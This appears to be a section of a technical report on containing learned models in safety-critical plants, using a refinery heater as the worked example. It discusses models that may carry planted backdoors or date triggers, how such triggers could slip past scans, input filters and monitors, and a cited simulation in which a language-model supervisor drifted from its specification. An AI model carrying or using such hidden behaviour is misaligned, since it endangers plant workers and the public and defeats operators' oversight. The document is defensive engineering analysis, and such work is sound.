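*Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*, from the French industrial-risk institute Ineris, also calls the standard unsuitable for complex learned algorithms. It proposes a new safety lifecycle, a minimum level of transparency, and proof of robustness through formal verification, testing and new performance measures.

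Most of the evidence from earlier sections could go into an assurance case for the heater. The refinery could use a proof to support the claim that the estimate never falls below the oil temperature, and 2,995 clean tests to support the claim that the failure rate in simulated upsets is low. The claim that nobody planted a backdoor would have the weakest support, because a clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. An assurance case makes this weakness easier to see but doesn't remove it.

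Supporters of learned safety functions can reasonably argue from history, because the objections to neural networks are nearly the same as those once raised against programmable controllers. Lundteigen writes that safety systems used electromechanical relays until the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers objected that software was less transparent, that its faults could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered them, and that people could change it too easily. The first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998, and programmable safety controllers are now ordinary equipment.

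Engineers accepted programmable controllers after they had worked out how to restrict and review the programs. Nobody has an equivalent method for a model's weights, so engineers may come to accept models too, but this precedent gives no reason to expect that soon.

CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, partly because it can invent plausible but false information. That reason doesn't apply to a soft sensor, which can only return a wrong temperature. The agencies are much less firm about AI in general, warning that it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own but not prohibiting this. That leaves open whether a small model might contribute to a decision that doesn't depend on it.

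### A model that can only add shutdowns

The case for a learned model is far stronger if the existing trip stays as it is and the model can only cut the fuel, with no way to block, delay or reset the trip. If a hidden behaviour keeps the model's estimate too low, the heater is as safe as it was without the model, provided that nobody neglects the thermometers because the model is there. IEC 61508 allows for something close to this. Analog Devices quotes a passage from Part 7 on how AI can efficiently support supervisory actions "in diverse channels of a system", meaning separate paths that do the job in different ways.

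The benefit is limited because the model closes the same valve as the existing trip. Suppose the PFD of 0.005 consists of 0.001 for the thermometers, 0.0005 for the logic and 0.0035 for the valve. Even a perfect model could remove only the thermometers' share, which would lengthen the interval between accidents from 2,000 years to 2,500.

The model is more useful for hot spots that the thermometers can't detect. If these hot spots burst a tube once in 1,000 years, the total accident rate is 0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.0015 a year, or one in 667 years. A model that catches 80% of them lowers the rate to 0.0007, or one in about 1,400 years. An 80% catch rate is a PFD of 0.2, which is too weak even for SIL 1, but the refinery can still use the model as extra protection. If it installs fewer thermometers because of the model, the heater depends on the model again, and the model needs the full evidence.

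How the designers connect the model matters as much as how good it is. Suppose they make it one of three sensors and cut the fuel only when at least two read too high. If each sensor independently misses one overheating event in 50, the group misses about one in 840. But if a hidden behaviour keeps the model's reading low during overheating, both of the other sensors must read high to cut the fuel, and the group misses about one in 25, which is worse than a single thermometer. If the model is the same soft sensor that the controller uses, adding it to the interlock also gives no protection against that sensor's own errors, because the low estimate that makes the controller add fuel also keeps the interlock input below its trip point.

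The drawback of this arrangement is false trips, which the standards count as safe failures. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* describes a safe failure as one that makes the safety function operate when it shouldn't. If a model makes 31.5 million estimates a year and one in a million is far too high, it would shut the heater down about 32 times a year. Engineers can require the estimate to stay high for a minute before it cuts the fuel. This prevents trips caused by brief errors, but not those caused by an error that lasts as long as a change of fuel.

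Suppose a burst tube costs $100 million and a false trip costs $500,000 in lost production. The model prevents 0.0008 bursts a year, which saves an average of $80,000 a year, so it pays for itself only if it causes less than one false trip every six years or so.

False trips can also be dangerous. After each one, the tubes cool, and they heat up again when operators relight the burners. If one restart in 2,000 led to an accident as bad as a burst tube, two false trips a year would cause 0.001 accidents a year, more than the model prevents. CISA and its partners add that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error.

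A backdoor can exploit this arrangement too, because a trigger that raises the estimate lets an attacker shut down the heater at will. For a refinery, that is mainly a financial loss. A power station or waterworks that stops can leave hospitals without electricity or water, so its owner can't assume an extra shutdown is harmless.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the extract that Myklebust and colleagues present, these include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A learned trip at a power station or waterworks would probably qualify, but oil refining isn't on the list. The heater's trip could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment,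 that EU law requires an outside body to assess.

As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The second condition might also cover a soft sensor in ordinary control, since a 40-degree error could burst a tube. But the Act's preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. An added trip input fits that description better than a model the firing controller needs.

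An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. Those for the listed infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for product safety components from 2 August 2028. The duties bear on hidden behaviour to different degrees:

| Duty | Who has it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Manage foreseeable risks and test the system | Vendor | Errors in conditions that the vendor thinks of |
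| Use relevant and representative data, and identify gaps | Vendor | A missing fuel or operating mode |
| Keep technical documents and build in automatic logs | Vendor | The history of a fault after an incident |
| Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Vendor | Tampering with data or the model, if the vendor looks for it |
| Follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs | Owner | Unusual behaviour in service |

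The cybersecurity duty in Article 15 comes closest to requiring a search for hidden behaviour. It calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison the training data or the pre-trained parts of a model. It doesn't name a method, a number of tests or an acceptable error rate. A vendor could argue that it complies by controlling who can edit its data, without scanning the finished model. For the listed infrastructure, the vendor assesses its own compliance, so the law doesn't require an outsider to examine the model before sale.

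European standards may eventually fill in the details. Myklebust and colleagues expect TS 22440 to lead to a harmonised standard, which manufacturers could use to show that they comply with EU law. Until then, an owner who wants a model searched for hidden behaviour has to require this in the purchase contract.

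## How can a plant be built to stay safe if the checks miss something?

A refinery can test, scan and verify the heater's model and still miss a hidden behaviour. Engineers can prepare for this by limiting what the model can do to the heater, whatever temperature the model reports. These limits work even if nobody knows what the trigger is, or whether there is one.

### Limits on what the model can do

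The strictest option is read-only placement, where the model's estimate appears on a screen but has no path to the fuel valve. A wrong estimate then does harm only if an operator acts on it. To enforce this, the refinery can send the sensor readings out through a data diode, a link with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. Data can travel in only one direction, so nobody can send a command or an update back into the plant through the link. CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer for plant data that must reach business networks, with an audited holding area along the way. But the estimate can't get back to the firing controller either, so the refinery would lose the automatic control it bought the model for.

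If the estimate does control the fuel, engineers can put limits in the controller's own code, where the vendor's software can't change them. Suppose 1% more fuel heats the metal by about two degrees. An estimate that is 40 degrees too low would then make the controller add 20% more fuel. The table shows what three limits would do if the metal were at 430 degrees and the oil at 350.

| Limit | Effect on a backdoor that lowers the estimate by 40 degrees |
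|---|---|
| The estimate can't fall below the oil temperature | None, because 390 is still above 350 |
| The estimate can't change by more than 0.5 degrees a second | The drop takes 80 seconds instead of one |
| The model can't add more than 5% to the fuel flow that conventional control would set | The metal gets 10 degrees hotter instead of 40 |

The rate limit only allows time for the error to show up on other instruments, but the fuel limit caps how much the tubes can overheat. The refinery can let the model reduce the fuel freely, since less fuel cools the tubes. However, the fuel limit also prevents the model from making full use of the heater on days when the tubes could safely run hotter.

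### Switching to a simpler controller

A fixed limit has to be tight enough for the worst moment, so it costs some performance all year. Run-time assurance instead leaves an unverified controller in charge until the plant gets close to danger. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software safely while it runs. For the heater, it could work like this:

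1. The firing controller uses the vendor's estimate to set the fuel valve. Nobody has to verify this part.
2. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, runs alongside it and calculates its own valve position every second.
3. A monitor reads the tube thermometers and compares the hottest one with a switch point.
4. At the switch point, the monitor hands the valve to the simple controller and sounds an alarm.
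5. The learned controller gets the valve back only after the metal has stayed well below the switch point for, say, ten minutes and an operator agrees. Without this delay, control could pass back and forth every few seconds.

The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the heater safe. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always do so, and puts the switch at its boundary. Suppose the tubes are made of an alloy with a limit of 650 degrees, which allows a higher trip setting than the 500 degrees used as an example earlier. The metal heats up by at most 0.5 degrees a second, and the simple controller needs 40 seconds to stop the rise. The switch must then come by

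650 − 0.5 × 40 = 630 degrees

Switching at 630 degrees leaves no room for error. If a thermometer may read 15 degrees low, the switch point has to drop to 615. If the metal heats up by 0.6 degrees a second on natural gas, it gains 24 degrees after the switch and reaches 654.

The design fails if the monitor gets its temperature readings from the vendor's model. If the model's estimate is 40 degrees too low, the monitor registers 630 when the metal is at 670, and the metal may reach 690 before the simple controller stops the rise. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows for mobile networks that a monitor that reads only the messages of the software it supervises cannot tolerate any corrupted data. The heater's monitor therefore needs its own thermometers. These cover only a few spots, so engineers have to lower the switch point further to allow for hotter metal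 in between. The separate trip stays in place in case the monitor or the simple controller fails.

The simple controller needs careful design too. One that measures only the temperature of the oil leaving the heater would not detect a coked tube and would keep heating it. A safer controller would first cut the fuel to a fixed low rate. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) calls for drills and simulations of such fallbacks before deployment. In its power network example, the fallback rotates supply cuts among customers, exempts clinics and lifts, and returns to conventional dispatch.

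Engineers disagree about how much of this has to be verified in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that requires extensive verification of the simple controller and the monitor. Another approach assumes nothing about the backup controller and uses software to check its plans as the plant runs, so the system can always return to the last plan that passed the safety check. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that a design of the second kind is safe without using any internal information about either controller. That would suit a sealed device, but the refinery would still need a trustworthy way to predict how the heater responds.

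### What simulated tests show

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, let a language model choose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each new target took effect, a gate copied the column's state into a simulator, ran it 30 minutes ahead and checked nine limits. If this run broke a limit, the gate blocked the new target and kept the last one it had accepted.

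The gate was most useful after a 20% rise in feed flow. In six of ten runs without the gate, the language model stopped aiming for the specification and repeatedly reset its target to the column's drifting state. The gate cut the 95th-percentile accumulated purity error from 11.5 to 0.77. But it let the early steps of the drift through, because each one looked harmless over the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate intervened, the last target it had accepted had drifted too, and in one documented case it blocked the language model's attempt to return to the specification.

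The gate also blocked a lot of normal operation. Of its 590 interventions in a larger test, 534 happened because the purity specification was set exactly at a safety limit, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point where the column behaved well, all 50 runs stopped at the first step. A refinery would have the same problem if it set the heater's normal target at 629 degrees and the switch point at 630.

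In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, Shamseldein (2026) tested a learned controller that adjusts 48 generators in a simulated power grid. One check covers line flows, voltages and the speed of changes, and another predicts the grid's frequency one second ahead. If either fails, a conventional PID controller takes over. The PID controller took over 0.78% of the time under the conditions the learned controller was trained for, but 99.9% of the time in a grid with more inertia, meaning more heavy spinning machinery to slow frequency changes. That grid stayed within its limits, but the learned controller would have been almost no use to its owner.

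The second check treats the whole grid as a single machine, so it can't detect one region's generators swinging against another's. In a linear analysis, the PID controller damped these swings about twice as well as the learned one, although Shamseldein warns that such an analysis doesn't fully capture the learned controller. A hidden behaviour that made the swings worse could pass both checks.

A safety check that looks only a short way ahead can also leave too little time to act. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) found that checking one step ahead helped a learned controller survive line failures for 158 of 200 steps, up from 50, but the average peak load on the lines was still 14% above the limit. This evidence is weak because it comes from a preprint that still contains placeholder text.

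Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, make the decision before a controller runs at all. Their software subjects it to simulated noise, delays and drift, and predicts the probability p that it fails. It then adds a safety margin q, based on 500 other controllers with known results:

- If p + q is at most 5%, the controller goes into service.
- If p alone is above 5%, the software rejects it.
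- In between, the software makes no decision, and conventional control runs the plant.

In simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. Conventional control had to take over in 11.4% of episodes. When conditions differed by 30% from those agreed in advance, the unsafe share rose to 19.4%. The method's guarantee also assumes that the new controller is like a random draw from the same pool as the 500 controllers, so it doesn't cover one that a vendor has sabotaged.

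How much a safeguard reduces performance depends on its design. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) notes that filters that continuously correct a controller's commands can make it chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth. Simplex avoids continuous correction, but it lets the learned controller operate only in states from which engineers can prove the simple controller can recover. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), however, proves that a permissive enough filter doesn't reduce long-run performance. To build a permissive filter for the heater, engineers would need to know accurately how fast the metal heats up on every fuel.

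### Monitoring the model in service

The switch at 630 degrees responds to hot metal, whatever the cause. Other measures can show that the model is wrong, sometimes before the metal gets hot.

| Measure | Could expose before harm | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A trigger made of unusual or impossible readings | A trigger within normal operation, or a date |
| Physical model | A large error, planted or accidental | A small error, or a condition that its equations leave out |
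| Model from another source | A backdoor that one vendor planted | A shortcut that both models learned |
| Logs | Slow drift, if somebody reviews them | A sudden error |
| Staged updates | A fault that appears in ordinary running | A trigger set for after the trial |

An input filter could block readings that change faster than the equipment allows, and combinations of readings that the plant never uses, such as the pump combination used as a trigger in the water-network experiment. It would miss a switch to natural gas unless a sensor measured the gas's heating value. If the filter checked one set of readings per second and wrongly rejected one in 1,000, it would make about 86 false rejections a day, so engineers might have it act only after several rejections in a row.

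*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a controller for local power networks that switches to a conventional optimiser when its uncertainty is high. The switch protects better against unfamiliar conditions than against backdoors, because a model trained to give a wrong answer in response to a trigger may show little uncertainty about that answer.

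To compare the heater's model with a physical one, software can add up the disagreement over time. Let f be the vendor's estimate and g the temperature that the physical model predicts. Every second, the software updates a running total S:

S ← max(0, S + (g − f) − 12)

Subtracting 12 allows for ordinary disagreement, so an estimate that is 40 degrees too low adds 28 a second. If the alarm sounds at 600, this error sets it off after 22 seconds, during which the metal can heat up by at most 11 degrees. An error of 15 degrees takes 200 seconds to detect, and one of 10 degrees never sets off the alarm. The calculation is only as accurate as g, so engineers have to correct g for coke, for example by using the tube thermometers and the oil's pressure drop, which grows as coke narrows the tube. *GURU* (2026) reports that the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in safety-significant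 roles.

A second learned model helps most if it differs from the first in more than its vendor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces shared failures. If the firing controller always uses the higher of the two models' estimates, a backdoor that lowers one estimate has no effect as long as the other is right.

Logs help engineers find the cause of an incident and replay the readings on a repaired model. Storing ten readings and one estimate every second takes about 1.4 gigabytes a year at four bytes per number. The log should also record the model's version, each fuel command and every switch to the simple controller. CISA and its partners advise logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of other machines and users. The refinery should keep the log where the vendor can't edit it.

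A new version of the model should first run beside the old one for some weeks without controlling anything. A refinery with four similar heaters could then install it on one of them and keep the old version ready on all four. During the trial, a trigger set for a particular date in the new version could affect only that one heater.

CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI control. For the heater, crossing the threshold for the running total S could automatically switch the fuel valve to the simple controller instead of only sounding an alarm.

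### Harm within the limits

A model can do a lot of damage without ever reaching 630 degrees. Suppose the tubes last 20 years at 590 degrees, and every extra 15 degrees halves their life. A model that reads 30 degrees too low would keep the metal at 620, and the tubes would wear out in five years. Engineers can watch for this by adding up the share of tube life that the heater has used:

D = Σ Δt / L(T)

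Here Δt is the time spent at temperature T, and L(T) is how long the tubes would last at that temperature. D grows by 0.05 a year at 590 degrees and by 0.2 a year at 620 degrees. A monthly review would show the difference early if T comes from thermometers rather than the suspect model.

Wasted energy is harder to notice. If the heater burns $20 million of fuel a year, a model that wastes 1% of it costs the refinery $200,000 a year, and changes in crude oil and weather could easily hide that loss. In Shamseldein's simulation, the learned controller's average generating cost was about 2% higher than the PID controller's, but costs varied by about 12% between runs. To detect the waste, the refinery could alternate weeks with and without the model and compare the fuel used per tonne of oil.

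The safeguards can cause losses. If a trigger pushed the heater to the switch point every few hours, the heater would keep switching to the simple controller and production would fall. Staff might then raise the switch point or disable the monitor to stop the interruptions. To prevent this, the refinery could require staff to take the model out of service after three unexplained switches in a week.

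A model that warns of coke or failing equipment can do harm by giving no warning, and limits on its output would not catch that. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it. The refinery can keep its older alarms and regularly replay readings from a past coking episode through the model to check that it still gives the warning. The replay tests only warnings for episodes like the recorded one.

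The agencies also warn that operators may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. At the Yokkaichi column, anyone hired since the learned controller took over the valves may never have adjusted them by hand. Practice without the model would preserve the skill and show whether the simple controller still works. One 12-hour shift a month is under 2% of the time, so the heater would lose little of the model's benefit.

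### When human approval helps

CISA and its partners recommend involving people in critical decisions because operators know the context and can catch errors, and because taking part keeps them trained. But no operator can approve 3,600 estimates an hour, and even approving only the switch to the simple controller would take time. Suppose an operator needs 80 seconds to notice an alarm, check the instruments and decide. The simple controller then needs another 40 seconds, and in those two minutes the metal could get 60 degrees hotter. The alarm would therefore have to sound at 590 degrees instead of 630. If the heater normally runs at 590, the alarm would sound all the time.

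Operators have even less time to react on a power grid. Shamseldein writes that as wind and solar plants replace heavy generators, frequency changes that used to take seconds now take hundreds of milliseconds, too fast for a person to respond. An automatic switch is the better safeguard in both cases, and the operator should be able to trigger it early but not block it.

Time to decide helps an operator only if they also have an independent reading. If the screen shows only the vendor's estimate, the operator sees 590 when the metal is at 630 and could reasonably approve more fuel. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. For the heater, the approval screen should show the vendor's estimate beside the tube thermometer readings, the physical model's prediction and the oil temperature.

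Operator approval works best for slow decisions, such as setting a new target temperature for the next shift, updating the model, or switching back to learned control, because the operator has minutes or days to compare the proposal with other evidence. If nobody answers, the software should keep the current setting, so a distracted operator can't approve a change by doing nothing.
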